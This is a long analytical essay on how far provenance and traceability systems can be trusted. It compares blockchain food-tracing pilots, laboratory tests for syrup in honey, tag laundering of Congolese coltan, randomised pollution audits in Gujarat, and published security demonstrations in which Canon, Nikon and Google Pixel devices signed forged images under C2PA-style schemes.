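The master's thesis *A Blockchain-enabled System to enhance Food Traceability in Local Food Supply Chains* (Kanjere, 2021) describes FoodPrint, a tracing system for a much shorter supply chain at the Oranjezicht City Farm Market in Cape Town. Farmers logged their harvests, the market logged the produce it stored, and shoppers scanned a code to see where their vegetables had come from. Kanjere observed the supply chain for five months and surveyed four farmers and 12 consumers.

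Scanning the code did not make consumers trust the supply chain more, because they already trusted it. Kanjere concludes that local food chains that people already trust don't benefit from a technology whose selling point is trust. With 12 people, the survey could easily have missed a small effect, and shoppers at a farmers' market are probably more trusting than most. Still, the result makes sense, since a customer who can talk to the farmer every Saturday has a better source than a code on a crate. Kanjere suggests automating data entry to reduce the risk of fraud, which implies that the pilot depended on people entering data honestly.

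Fish are harder to trace because the first entry happens at sea. ICT Update's *The rise of blockchain technology in agriculture* describes a blockchain project that the conservation group WWF announced in January 2018 to crack down on illegal tuna fishing. WWF planned to attach a radio tag to each fish on board the vessel and log the tag with readers on the boat, at the dock and in the factory. Two years earlier, the London company Provenance ran a trial in Indonesia where tuna fishers registered their catch by text message and local organisations vouched for their working conditions.

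The tag removes some typing and makes it harder to sell the same certified fish twice. It can't establish that the boat caught the tuna legally, because a crew could tag an illegal fish as easily as a legal one. A separate record of the boat's position would help, since it wouldn't depend on the crew's word. ICT Update also mentions GoGo Chicken, a Chinese scheme that puts a tracking bracelet on each bird's ankle and posts the data online. Those data likewise describe whatever is wearing the bracelet, which may not be the original bird.

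### Did the pilots test whether records were true?

Walmart's mango pilot made records faster to retrieve, but this did not hold for the field as a whole. The pilots seldom tested whether the records were true.

| Pilot | Source of the first entry | Main result reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walmart mangoes | Firms' images of paper audits and certificates | Trace time fell from nearly seven days to 2.2 seconds |
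| Walmart pork | Tags, cameras and truck sensors, with data from firms | Tracking from one supplier to stores |
| UK beef | Official inspections | Easier searching across abattoirs |
| UK pork exports | Official vets and the processor | Possible gains in speed and accuracy |
| BeefLedger | Farm registration, with co-signing of later changes | Consumer responses to a prototype |
| Cape Town market | Farmers' and the market's own logs | No increase in consumers' trust |

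Walmart timed a lookup, while the other teams mostly reported whether the software worked, what participants thought of it and what stood in the way of a bigger system. The other schemes plausibly made retrieval faster too, since digital records are usually quicker to search than paper, but Walmart's single result doesn't show that they did.

The second half of the summary is more accurate. The accounts of the Walmart and UK pilots do not describe anyone testing the goods and comparing the results with the entries. The UK beef pilot came closest, because its entries were examination results, but it had no second examination to check how often the first was wrong. The BeefLedger team designed a defence against false entries but had not yet tested it on anyone with a reason to lie.

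The organisers could easily have tested the records' accuracy by sending a random sample of the mangoes to a laboratory, or by planting false entries and counting how many the participants noticed. Either test would have produced an error rate, which is the figure a buyer most needs. Walmart struggled to retrieve records, but retrieval is already easy for signed media as long as the manifest stays with the file, because a validator can read it quickly. The missing figure is again the share of signed records that were false when they were made.

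### Volunteers and dishonest firms

Even a careful accuracy test would have had a sampling problem. The Food Standards Agency says it chose projects that let it work with willing industry players interested in improvement. That is a sensible way to get software working, but a firm that sells horsemeat as beef is unlikely to volunteer for a tracing trial run by the food regulator. If such a firm did join, it could stop cheating during the trial and resume afterwards.

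The pilots were also too small to reveal much about rare fraud. If 5% of all mango lots carried a false statement, and Walmart's 23 lots were a random sample, the chance that the sample contained no false lot would be 31% (0.95^23). Even if a laboratory had tested all 23 lots and found every entry true, the real rate of false lots could still have been as high as 12%, at the 95% confidence level. The true uncertainty would be greater, because the lots came from only 16 farms and those farms knew that Walmart was watching.

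Pilots with volunteers can show that honest firms are able to use a system, how long the work takes and where they make innocent mistakes, but not how often dishonest firms would enter false data or whether a permanent record would deter them. Yiannas's prediction that people would "self-govern" may be right, but the mango pilot could not have tested it. Early users of Content Credentials are a similar group, since camera makers and news organisations that choose to sign their pictures tend to have reputations to protect.

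Evidence about dishonest firms has to come from checks on goods that don't require the seller's consent, such as border inspections, unannounced audits and laboratory tests.

### What became of the schemes

Walmart expanded its work with IBM after the pilots. Kamath lists Dole, Driscoll's, Kroger, Nestlé, Tyson and Unilever among the companies that joined, and in September 2018 Walmart told its leafy green suppliers to put their records on the system within a year. A large buyer can require firms to make entries, which partly gets around the volunteer problem, but this doesn't ensure that the entries are true.

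In November 2022, IBM and the shipping company Maersk announced that they would close TradeLens, their blockchain platform for shipping documents, because the industry had not cooperated widely enough. It went offline in early 2023. An editor's note to *Enterprise centered and customer centered blockchains in supply chains* (Kim and Yao, 2023) called blockchain's initial success in supply chains minimal but hoped for a resurgence.

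The public pilots tended to change focus. The UK agency moved on to shared legal rules for data and a set of tools that would work with blockchains or ordinary databases, so that companies could take part whatever technology they used. In the Netherlands, a follow-on project covered bananas, farmers' incomes and the transport of manure. QUT lists funding for BeefLedger only up to 2020. The closure of TradeLens and the UK agency's change of direction both fit Hileman's finding that getting competitors to share data was harder than building the software. C2PA faces some of the same difficulty with platforms that have little to gain from preserving manifests.

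The most lasting result may be a regulation that doesn't require a blockchain. Yiannas left Walmart in 2018 for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which issued a food traceability rule in November 2022. The rule covers higher-risk foods such as leafy greens, soft cheeses, many kinds of fish, and tropical fruit, including mangoes. Firms must give each lot a code and record specified details about it at each main step, such as harvesting, cooling, packing, shipping and receiving. If the FDA requests these records during an outbreak, firms normally have 24 hours to provide them.

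The rule's original compliance date was 20 January 2026. The FDA proposed a 30-month delay after companies said they needed more time to coordinate with one another, and Congress directed the agency not to enforce the rule before 20 July 2028. The 24-hour limit suggests that regulators care more about having complete records from every firm than about getting them in seconds. Firms write the records themselves, and the rule does not require anyone to test the food against them.

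## Audits and laboratory tests: how false declarations were caught

Over about four months starting in the autumn of 2021, officials in 17 European countries took 320 samples from imported honey shipments. A European Commission laboratory tested each sample for added sugar syrup and found signs of it in 147, or 46%.

The blockchain pilots left out this step, in which someone examines the goods without relying on the paperwork. Each honey shipment had an official entry document, which the researchers used to reconstruct its route, but only laboratory tests could reveal the syrup in the honey.

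### Syrup in honey

The law allows nothing to be added to honey, but dealers have a financial incentive to dilute it with syrup. Ždiniaková, Lörchner and colleagues (2023), in *EU Coordinated action to deter certain fraudulent practices in the honey sector*, put the average price of imported honey at €2.32 a kilo and that of rice syrup at €0.40 to €0.60. At those prices, a dealer who replaces a fifth of a 20-tonne load with syrup saves about €7,300.

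The traditional test uses carbon isotopes. Sugar from maize and sugarcane contains slightly more carbon-13, a heavier form of carbon, than sugar from most of the flowers that bees visit, because these plants absorb carbon by a different chemical route. Syrup adds sugar to honey but almost no protein, so if the sugar in a jar contains more carbon-13 than the protein, somebody has probably added maize or cane syrup.

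By 2021 this test no longer caught the cheats. Ždiniaková and colleagues concluded that the cheats had switched to syrups made from rice, wheat or sugar beet, whose carbon looks much like honey's. The test is probably still useful, because cheats might go back to maize syrup if laboratories stopped looking for it.

The laboratory therefore added newer tests. One measures the carbon isotopes in each type of sugar separately and compares the differences with limits that other researchers derived from 451 authentic honeys. Others check for traces of manufacturing, such as long sugar chains that remain when a manufacturer breaks down starch incompletely. However, a manufacturer who knows what laboratories look for can purify the syrup further to remove these traces. The isotope tests should detect maize or cane syrup above about 1% of the honey, but rice, wheat or beet syrup only above about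 10%.

A sample needed only one marker to count as suspicious, and 56% of the suspicious samples had just one. This rule catches more cheats but raises the risk of accusing honest producers. If the tests catch a share s of adulterated loads and wrongly flag a share f of honest ones, the flagged share is r = s·x + f·(1 − x), where x is the true share of adulterated loads. Rearranging gives

x = (r − f) ÷ (s − f).

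If the tests catch 80% of adulterated loads and wrongly flag 5% of unadulterated ones, the true share of adulterated loads is about 55%, not 46%. If they catch every adulterated load but wrongly flag 10% of unadulterated ones, it is 40%. Nobody knows the tests' real detection and false-positive rates, and sampling error adds five or six percentage points of uncertainty either way.

The same formula shows why it is hard to say whether honey fraud has increased. An EU-wide round of tests in 2015–17 flagged only 14% of samples, but it used different methods and, according to the European Commission, also covered honey from inside the EU. If the true rate had been 46% all along, the earlier tests would have had to miss about 70% of the adulterated honey to flag only 14% of samples. That seems possible, given how well the newer syrups imitate honey.

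The 2021 figure is still unusually good evidence because officials chose the shipments at random. Most fraud figures come from testing suspicious goods, which overstates how common fraud is. But Ždiniaková and colleagues warn against generalising beyond the months they sampled.

Even a good test does little to deter fraud if nobody acts on the results, and a flagged sample did not necessarily lead to punishment. The laboratory's methods fell outside its formal accreditation, so a national authority might have to test the honey again before taking action. Ingredients Network quotes the Commission as strongly suspecting that much of the flagged honey was still on the market, undetected.

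Some false labels are easier to test. A laboratory can identify a fish fillet by comparing a short stretch of its DNA with reference DNA from known species, and a dealer who sells cheap fish under an expensive name can't change that DNA. But the test can't establish which boat caught the fish or whether it did so legally, and buyers of sustainable seafood mostly want to know things like these.

### Genuine tags on smuggled ore

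Coltan is the ore of tantalum, a metal used in the capacitors of phones and laptops. Mines around Rubaya, in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, produce about 15% of the world's tantalum. The armed group M23, which Rwanda backs, captured the mines in April 2024. International buyers don't want to finance the war, so smugglers need to hide where the ore came from.

The tin industry set up a programme called ITSCI to help buyers trace such minerals. Rwandan state agents tag bags of ore with unique numbers that are supposed to link each bag to a mine. Global Witness, in *Who buys Rwanda’s smuggled coltan?* (2026), reported that smugglers get genuine tags for Congolese ore. Four traders told the campaign group that exporters in ITSCI bought their smuggled coltan and that it received tags. One said the exporter's staff attach the tags in Kigali "and thus it becomes Rwandan coltan".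 Another said he could phone the mining authorities and get as many tags as he needed.

The number on such a tag would pass any check, just as a false picture signed by a genuine camera passes validation.

ITSCI (2026) rejected much of this, replying that Global Witness had identified no specific shipment linked to conflict financing and had relied on broad associations with companies. It said that agents don't receive unlimited tags, because ITSCI hands them out every two weeks according to how much each mine could plausibly produce. It also said that it does not certify minerals, much as C2PA says that Content Credentials do not establish truth. When Global Witness made similar allegations in 2022, ITSCI (2022) called the claim of systemic laundering "an extraordinary exaggeration" and contrasted the group's 90 interviews with its own 120 permanent field staff.

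The traders' accounts are serious evidence that the practice exists, particularly because the traders describe their own conduct. The accounts don't show how common it is, because Global Witness sought out smugglers. Counts of reported incidents don't show this either, since a high count could result from widespread fraud or from having many inspectors. ITSCI says it recorded 184 incidents involving plausibility or tags in 2025, while Global Witness counted 70.

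ITSCI acted on some of the evidence by suspending four of the exporters that Global Witness named, but three of them moved to another tracing programme, Better Mining. Global Witness says that two companies sourced conflict coltan while working with Better Mining, which denies having tagged any. When programmes compete for the same exporters, a strict one may lose the worst firms without stopping their trade.

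### Comparing exports with possible output

As with organic grain, auditors can compare a country's coltan exports with what its mines could yield, a check called volume reconciliation. It requires no laboratory but depends on honestly reported production figures.

Rwanda's figures look suspicious. Its coltan exports grew more than 2.5 times between 2021 and 2025, according to Global Witness. The Rwanda Development Board declared that the country mined a combined 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes of tin, tantalum and tungsten ore a year. UN experts found that this total conflicted with data from the national statistics institute, independent geological studies and ITSCI's records. They believe Rwanda inflated it to disguise smuggled ore, according to *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at ‘unprecedented levels’, UN says*. Government spokesperson Yolande Makolo replied that Rwanda has a regulated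 mining sector and has invested in processing.

If the experts are right, cheats adapt to volume checks by overstating what a mine can produce, which makes room for ore from another mine. Suppose a mine yields three tonnes a fortnight, but its operator has persuaded the scheme that it can yield five. The mine then receives enough tags for two extra tonnes. Rationing tags still limits the fraud to the overstated amount.

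Three sets of trade figures show why it is difficult to draw firm conclusions.

| Rwandan coltan | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exports that ITSCI recorded | 2,354 tonnes | 2,038 tonnes |
| Rwanda's official exports | about 2,400 tonnes | about 2,600 tonnes |
| Imports that other countries reported | 2,909 tonnes | 3,264 tonnes |

According to ITSCI's July 2026 statement, official exports rose by 212 tonnes, or 9%, from 2024 to 2025, and the approximate official totals follow from those figures. In 2024 nearly all official exports carried ITSCI tags. In 2025 the tagged amount fell while the total rose, which is consistent with exporters moving to other schemes. ITSCI says its suspension of tag deliveries to some mining companies contributed to the fall.

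Other countries reported importing roughly 700 tonnes more from Rwanda in 2025 than Rwanda said it exported. Global Witness treats such a gap as a sign of possible smuggling out of Rwanda, but ITSCI notes that import data may include goods in storage. ITSCI also says that a region's mineral exports often rise or fall by 20% to 30% in a year. Applied to 2024's tagged exports, that range is roughly 470 to 700 tonnes, so a smuggler could hide a lot of ore within normal yearly variation.

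ITSCI and Global Witness disagree about a UN estimate that 120 tonnes a month crossed into Rwanda after M23 took the mines. ITSCI multiplied this by twelve to get 1,440 tonnes a year and called it implausible, because its tagged exports grew by only 300 tonnes in 2024. But M23 held the mines for only about eight months of that year, which gives 960 tonnes, still about three times the recorded increase. Global Witness answers that smuggling was already high before the takeover, so the increase understates the total. It also suspects that some ore left Rwanda untagged.

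Better data could probably resolve much of this. Global Witness asked for production figures by mine and transactions by supplier, but ITSCI refused, citing commercial confidentiality. The choice of mines also matters. In 2022 ITSCI complained that Global Witness had found a discrepancy at one Congolese trading centre by comparing the output of about seven officially validated sites with tags from about 25 mines.

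### An origin test for ore

A laboratory can also test where ore came from. Germany's geological institute, BGR, began developing a method called the analytical fingerprint in 2006. Technicians select about 50 mineral grains from a shipment and vaporise tiny parts of them with a laser. According to BGR, they then measure the chemical composition and estimate the ore's age. Statistical software compares the results with reference samples from the mine named in the documents. BGR's *Analytical Fingerprint (AFP) in Rwanda* likens this to a DNA test.

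The method assesses whether the stated origin is plausible. BGR's *Introduction to the Analytical Fingerprint* describes it as an occasional check on tags, not a replacement for them. It belongs early in the supply chain, before an exporter blends a container load, because smuggled ore is often mixed with Rwandan ore, after which tracing it is "virtually impossible", according to *Major Rwandan coltan exporter bought smuggled Congolese minerals, UN report says*.

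A natural resources expert told Global Witness that Rwanda has repeatedly refused to apply the test and has questioned its reliability. Global Witness says the method cost millions of dollars to develop and has never been used for its intended purpose. BGR has been collecting reference samples in Rwanda and helped set up a laboratory in Kigali to prepare them, so equipment doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

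Before shipping coltan, exporters usually pay for a cheaper test, in which a laboratory measures the ore's metal content. Global Witness saw a result with more than 41% tantalum, although Rwandan coltan typically contains much less. A high grade can't prove that ore is Congolese, but investigators could use it to choose which bags to examine first. The laboratory company declined to comment.

The Rwandan state supervises tagging and profits from the trade through a 5% tax on mineral exports. According to Global Witness, it could also decide whether the origin test took place, which would make the test of little use as an independent check.

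### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Conflicts of interest are common in auditing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment that measured how much they matter in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the factories studied must submit a yearly pollution audit to the state regulator. An auditor visits three times a year to sample air and water. Ordinarily the factory chooses and pays the auditor, who therefore has good reason to become known as lenient.

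Before the experiment, both factories and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. That was less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were probably inventing them.

The sample contained 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for two years and left the other 240 as they were. Four things changed for the first group:

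- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit. Factories under the old rules reported paying about 24,000.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditor's readings again, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to these re-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

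Near the end, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the factories that were under the old rules, where auditors weren't expecting them. The researchers could then compare each set of auditors' reports with an independent measurement.

| Share of pollution readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| According to the auditor | about 85% | about 67% |
| According to the independent re-check | about 56% | about 62% |
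| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. For one air pollutant, auditors under the old rules reported that 73% of factories emitted between 75% and 100% of the limit. The re-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

Some factories could have cleaned up for the day of the audit, since they knew when the auditor was coming, and this would also make audits look better than surprise re-checks. But it can't easily explain why auditors reported fewer very clean factories than the re-checks found. Writing down a number just under the limit cost auditors less than measuring, even when the client would have preferred the true number.

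The change also doesn't seem to come from better auditors joining the scheme. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules.

Factories then polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The average reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

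The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the first group got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, though other things could have changed that year. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. With higher pay alone, auditors can still take bribes, and with re-checks alone, they still want to please the client who may hire them again. Random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the work.

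The reform was fairly cheap, adding 21,000 rupees (about $420) to the cost of each audit. Duflo and colleagues estimate that travel, sampling and laboratory work cost about 26,000 rupees an audit. If a re-check costs the same, repeating one audit in five would add about $100 per audit. With 20% checked, the penalty for lying would need to be only five times the gain, compared with fifty times in the earlier example.

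About 30% of the factories in each group submitted no audit in a typical year, although the law required one. Some were probably exempt, but others may have chosen to risk a fine rather than an accurate report, which is comparable to stripping the provenance data from a file. The experiment also lasted only two years, which may have been too short for factories and their new auditors to work out how to collude.

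### Which of these checks a photograph allows

The Gujarat method transfers best to the certification of cameras. If a manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory that evaluates its product, the laboratory has the same reason to be lenient as the old auditors had. A certification body could instead assign laboratories at random and pay them from a common fund. It could also buy cameras from ordinary shops and try to make them sign something false, as the equivalent of a surprise re-check, since a maker may take special care with the unit it submits.

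News agencies could re-check photographs too. An editor could pick one picture in twenty at random and ask a colleague to phone a witness or compare it with other photographers' work from the same event. Even this low rate of checking might discourage staff photographers from faking pictures, because they could lose their jobs. The method works poorly for pictures from strangers, whom an editor often can't find or punish.

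Laboratory tests have a partial counterpart for images. Every image sensor has tiny fixed irregularities that leave a faint pattern in its pictures, and an examiner can use this pattern to match a picture to a camera. Like the ore test, this method checks a stated origin against reference samples, in this case other images from the camera. But a photo of a fake shown on a screen would pass, because it carries the pattern of the camera that took it. Software that looks for traces of AI generation is closer to the syrup tests and shares their weakness, since forgers who can get the software can revise a fake until it passes.

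Volume reconciliation works better for cameras than for pictures, because one camera can't be in Nairobi and Oslo within the same hour, or take 50,000 photographs in a day. A certificate authority that noticed such a pattern could suspect a stolen key. The check works only if the certificate or key identifies a single device, and that could expose a photographer who needs to stay anonymous. It would also miss a forger who signs one false picture at a believable time and place.

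The trust list accepts several certificate authorities, so makers could switch between them as the exporters switched between schemes. A maker that one authority refuses could apply to a more lenient one, and most viewers would see the same valid result from either. Authorities could reduce this risk by sharing their refusals and the reasons for them.

A large social media platform could easily draw a random sample of signed pictures to produce a figure like the 46% for honey, but investigators would have to record the answer as unknown for many of the pictures.

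## Security demonstrations: genuine cameras that signed false images

One way to test a signing camera is to try to make it sign a picture it never took. Outside researchers have done this several times since 2010. They usually publish the forgeries, so anyone can easily confirm the results with the official checking software, even when the researchers gain from the publicity.

### Stolen keys at Canon and Nikon

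In the 2000s, years before C2PA existed, Canon and Nikon built signing into their more expensive cameras and supplied software to check the signatures. They intended these features for police forces, insurers and news agencies. The Associated Press used Canon's version, which signed the time and place of a picture as well as the image.

On 30 November 2010 ElcomSoft, a Moscow company that makes computer forensics tools, announced that it had extracted the signing keys from Canon cameras. A forger with such a key can sign any file on an ordinary computer. ElcomSoft's *Canon Original Data Security System Compromised* (2010) reports that Canon's own checking software accepted doctored photographs as originals. One showed an astronaut planting a Soviet flag on the moon, according to *Analyst Finds Flaws in Canon Image Verification System* (2010), a blog post that quotes Network World. SecurityWeek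 reported that every Canon camera with the Original Data Security feature had the weakness.

Five months later ElcomSoft did the same to Nikon. Katalov (2011), in *Nikon Image Authentication System*, blames the way Nikon's cameras handled the private key. The cameras hashed the picture and its metadata separately and signed both hashes, much as C2PA cameras do now, and ElcomSoft did not need to break that step. Engadget's *Nikon Image Authentication Software validates Photoshop phonies* (2011) reproduced one of the forgeries, which showed Steve Jobs and Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's president, with a Granny Smith apple.

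The theft also cast doubt on the honest pictures those cameras had already signed. Katalov lists nine affected models. A thief can put any date on a forgery, so a signed picture dated 2008 became no better as evidence than one dated 2011. Schneier (2011), in *Nikon Image Authentication System Cracked*, recalled co-writing a paper fifteen years earlier that proposed a hash chain for this situation. In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the record before it. Someone who later steals the key can't insert a forgery into the earlier sequence without breaking the chain, as long as an outsider holds a copy of a later hash.

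Nikon and Canon did little in response beyond publishing notices that offered no fix. ElcomSoft contacted Nikon's offices in the United States, Europe and Japan and received a standard message about asking the dealer. By July 2011 Nikon USA had posted an advisory, reprinted in The Digital Picture's *Nikon Posts Image Authentication Software Service Advisory* (2011). In it, Nikon confirmed only that other websites had published reports of a vulnerability. Canon was franker, conceding in *Alteration of image originality verification data* that its software might wrongly verify retouched images as authentic.

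Katalov thought a real fix would require Nikon to redesign how its cameras stored keys, generate a new key and revoke the old one through a software update, and he doubted that Nikon would do it. C2PA has since added some of the missing safeguards, including expiry dates, revocation and third-party time stamps.

### Nikon tries again

Nikon returned to signing on 27 August 2025, when it released new firmware (built-in software) for its Z6III camera. The firmware supported the Nikon Authenticity Service, which follows the C2PA standard and was still officially in beta. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and creators whose work demands a high level of trust.

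The Z6III can blend several exposures into one picture, and the photographer can choose an existing raw file (unprocessed sensor data) as one of them. The camera did not require this file to be one of its own signed pictures, and it signed the blended result as its own photograph.

Adam Horshack, a photographer with two Z6IIIs, found this within about a week. Only one of his cameras had signing on, and he got it to sign a picture whose visible content all came from the other. The picture read "Hacked by Horshack!", and the Content Authenticity Initiative's online checker accepted it, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*.

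That picture was still a photograph of sorts, because the other camera had taken it from a screen. Later in September Horshack got the camera to sign a picture that no camera had taken, an image of a pug in a pilot's uniform flying an airliner, which he had made with Google's Gemini. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* describes the result as a one-to-one digital copy, so a search for the blur or patterning of a photographed screen would have found nothing. The pug had an odd purple tint, which Horshack attributed to a crude colour conversion that he hadn't had time to improve.

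Horshack obtained a genuine signature without stealing the key or breaking any cryptography, much as smuggled coltan has carried genuine tags. The signing worked as designed, but the rest of the camera's software let it receive images that should not have been signed.

This gap looks easy to close. PetaPixel suggested that the camera could refuse to blend unsigned files, or not sign blended pictures. Under the C2PA standard, the camera could instead list the imported file as an ingredient with no manifest of its own, which would show viewers that part of the picture has no known origin.

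It is harder to think of every such feature before a product ships. *Photo news*, a column on the German technology site heise online, proposed that member companies check each other's new firmware for gaps. Rivals would have a better motive to find faults than a laboratory that the maker chooses and pays. However, they would need access to unreleased products, and competitors in the UK meat pilots were reluctant to share even routine data.

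### What Nikon withdrew, and when

Accounts of the case are easy to confuse on dates because Nikon acted in stages.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 27 August 2025 | Nikon released the firmware with C2PA signing |
| 4 September 2025 | Nikon confirmed the fault |
| 5 September 2025 | Nikon Rumors reported that Nikon had suspended the service |
| Later in September 2025 | Nikon emailed registered users to say that it would invalidate every certificate issued so far |
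| 25 August 2026 | The service was still off |
| 14 October 2026 | Nikon released new Z6III firmware whose list of changes does not mention signing |

Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) reports the suspension, and its *Nikon sent out a new notice* contains the full email. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* gives 4 September as the day the fault was discovered, but Nikon's email gives it as the day the fault was confirmed. The email announced that revocation was coming but gave no date for it. Revocation had taken effect by the time of PetaPixel's second article, also from September, since Horshack's forgeries failed when he forced a checking tool to look for revoked certificates.

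By default the tools did not check, so they continued to accept the pug image. The suspension stopped new users from getting certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until it next connected to Nikon's cloud service, which then deleted the certificate.

Revocation also hurt honest photographers. Nikon withdrew all the certificates, including those of people who had never blended images, and told them that the credentials on their pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". The service had been open for only about nine days, so those affected were its earliest adopters and the number of pictures was probably small.

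Horshack told PetaPixel that Nikon had done everything it could to address the fault quickly and comprehensively. That seems fair about the first month, particularly compared with 2011, but the repair has been much slower. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* noted in 2025 that Nikon had given no timetable, and almost a year later Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) described the service as still disabled. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) lists fixes for overexposed bursts and trouble with older lenses, but no fix to signing or return of the service.

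Nikon has also been working with the news agency Agence France-Presse on a watermark that future cameras would add to pictures, according to heise online. The watermark could help identify a photograph after a platform strips its manifest. It wouldn't help with a fault like the Z6III's, because a camera that marks every picture its software produces would have marked the pug image too.

### A phone that signs for its owner

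On 25 August 2026 David Buchanan, an independent researcher, published an AI-generated picture that the Content Authenticity Initiative's checker reported as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app. Buchanan had also uploaded a forged video, which YouTube labelled "Captured with a camera".

Buchanan (2026) explains in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* that the Pixel was the target because it was supposed to be the strongest implementation. Lynch and Hanna (2025) had announced for Google in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that the Pixel's camera app held Assurance Level 2, the highest grade C2PA defines, and that Android was the only mobile platform whose apps could then reach it.

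The phone keeps its private keys in a protected part of its hardware, which on newer Pixels is a separate security chip. The chip signs data on request but never releases a key, which rules out the kind of key extraction ElcomSoft carried out on Canon and Nikon cameras. Before Google's servers issue a certificate, the phone must supply an attestation, a signed report on whether its start-up software is locked, its operating system is the maker's own and its security updates are current. An owner who replaces the operating system in the usual way fails this check and gets no certificate.

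The weakness appears when someone exploits a security flaw to take control of the phone while it is running. The start-up software is still locked, the operating system is still the maker's and the updates are still current, so every statement in the attestation remains true. Google's servers then issue a certificate to a phone that someone else controls. The attacker can't extract the signing key but can have the chip sign any files they like in the camera app's name, because the chip has no reliable way to check that a request came from the app.

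Buchanan describes two ways to get that control. One is to exploit a software flaw. Google can patch the flaw and then refuse certificates to phones without the patch. But when Buchanan wrote, working attacks on fully updated Pixels were already public, so forging no longer took special equipment. Buchanan says AI language models are part of the reason such attacks now appear faster than Google can ship patches. Governments and phone forensics companies also keep private collections of unreported flaws.

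The other way is to interfere physically with the phone's electronics, which was Buchanan's original method. Patches mostly can't remove a hardware weakness, so Buchanan calls C2PA on Android broken in a way that nobody can realistically repair. Buchanan's first attack still worked on Pixels, but a security update that switched on an extra protection stopped it on a cheap Samsung phone. Software can therefore block at least some physical attacks, although Buchanan doubts that it will be enough in practice.

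Buchanan says that the relevant parties had received reports of all this at least 90 days before publication. The only visible reaction from Google that Buchanan describes came on the day of publication, when the "Captured with a camera" label disappeared from the forged video. Buchanan presumed that somebody had removed it by hand, and linked to another forgery. Removing the label from one video does nothing about other fakes, and patching the public flaws would not stop the physical attack.

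The phone did protect its key, so the highest assurance level wasn't an outright mistake. But C2PA's grade is supposed to cover a product's inputs as well as its keys, and here a forger could choose any input. An assessor who checks the design and the phone's condition when the certificate is issued can't see what happens to the phone afterward.

### A time stamp on nothing

A camera's record of when it took a picture is weak evidence if the owner controls the camera. C2PA addresses this with trusted time stamps from an outside service that the forger doesn't control.

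*How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, 2026) described in October how to change an image after its signature has been time-stamped. Its example, made in August, is a photograph of a lottery ticket with the winning numbers for 28 August 2026. The photograph has a valid signature, and a genuine time stamp shows that the signature existed hours before the draw, but Buchanan edited the numbers in after the draw.

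The weakness is in the standard, which lets the signer exclude far more from the hash than the manifest's own bytes. Buchanan's hash covered none of the picture, so the time stamp did not cover it either, though the time stamping service did nothing wrong. Neal Krawetz, one of the outside researchers who dispute that C2PA meets its own goals, had complained in June 2025 about large exclusions. As of 2 October 2026, none of the checking tools Buchanan could find flagged anything unusual.

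In C2PA's example, a news producer rejects a recycled video because the original manifest has an earlier time stamp. But a forger who had prepared in advance could produce an "original" with an early date. Validators could easily reject files that skip everything, but a small gap in the right place could also change how a picture looks. Buchanan therefore recommends that the standard name the parts each file format may skip, and that validators reject files that skip anything else.

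### Stealing a key, misusing it, and feeding it false input

A valid signature on a false picture can come about in three ways, and a fix for one often does nothing about the others.

| | Stolen key | Misused key | False input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What goes wrong | The private key leaves the device | The key stays put, but someone other than the approved software controls it | The key and its controls are intact, but the picture they receive is not what it appears to be |
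| Example | Canon in 2010, Nikon in 2011 | Pixel Camera in 2026 | Nikon Z6III in 2025 |
| What the forger needs for each fake | A computer | The compromised device | A genuine device and a way in for the picture |
| Main defence | Storing the key in a chip that never releases it | Keeping intruders out of the device, or noticing them | Limiting what the device accepts and signs |

Key theft is the most damaging attack because the forger can copy the key and pass it on. Protected chips seem to prevent it fairly well, since Buchanan did not extract the Pixel's key even with full control of the phone. An assurance that the key never left the chip is therefore true of the Pixel, but it rules out only theft, not other ways of getting a false image signed.

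The forger needs a particular compromised device, but one person with such a phone could sign pictures for other people, who would need no skill. The issuer could withdraw the phone's certificates if it could identify the phone, but the Pixel's attestation provides no reliable way to do so.

Giving a camera false input takes the least technical skill, and even a determined manufacturer can never completely prevent it. Nikon's blending feature provided one way to do it. Another is to feed in data behind the lens, which some designs try to block by signing inside the image sensor. A third is to point the camera at a screen, which works even if the product has no flaw. Buchanan suspects that if Apple builds its own system, its control of both hardware and software could leave photographing screens as the easiest attack.

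Cleanup is also harder for Google than for Nikon. Nikon could cancel every certificate from one camera model's nine days of use with little harm to honest customers. Pixel 10 phones add credentials to every photograph from the camera app, and Google's servers cannot distinguish a compromised phone from an uncompromised one. Withdrawing every certificate that might be tainted would discredit a huge number of genuine pictures in order to deal with perhaps a handful of false ones. This choice becomes harder as more people use a signing system.

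### Possible, but how common?

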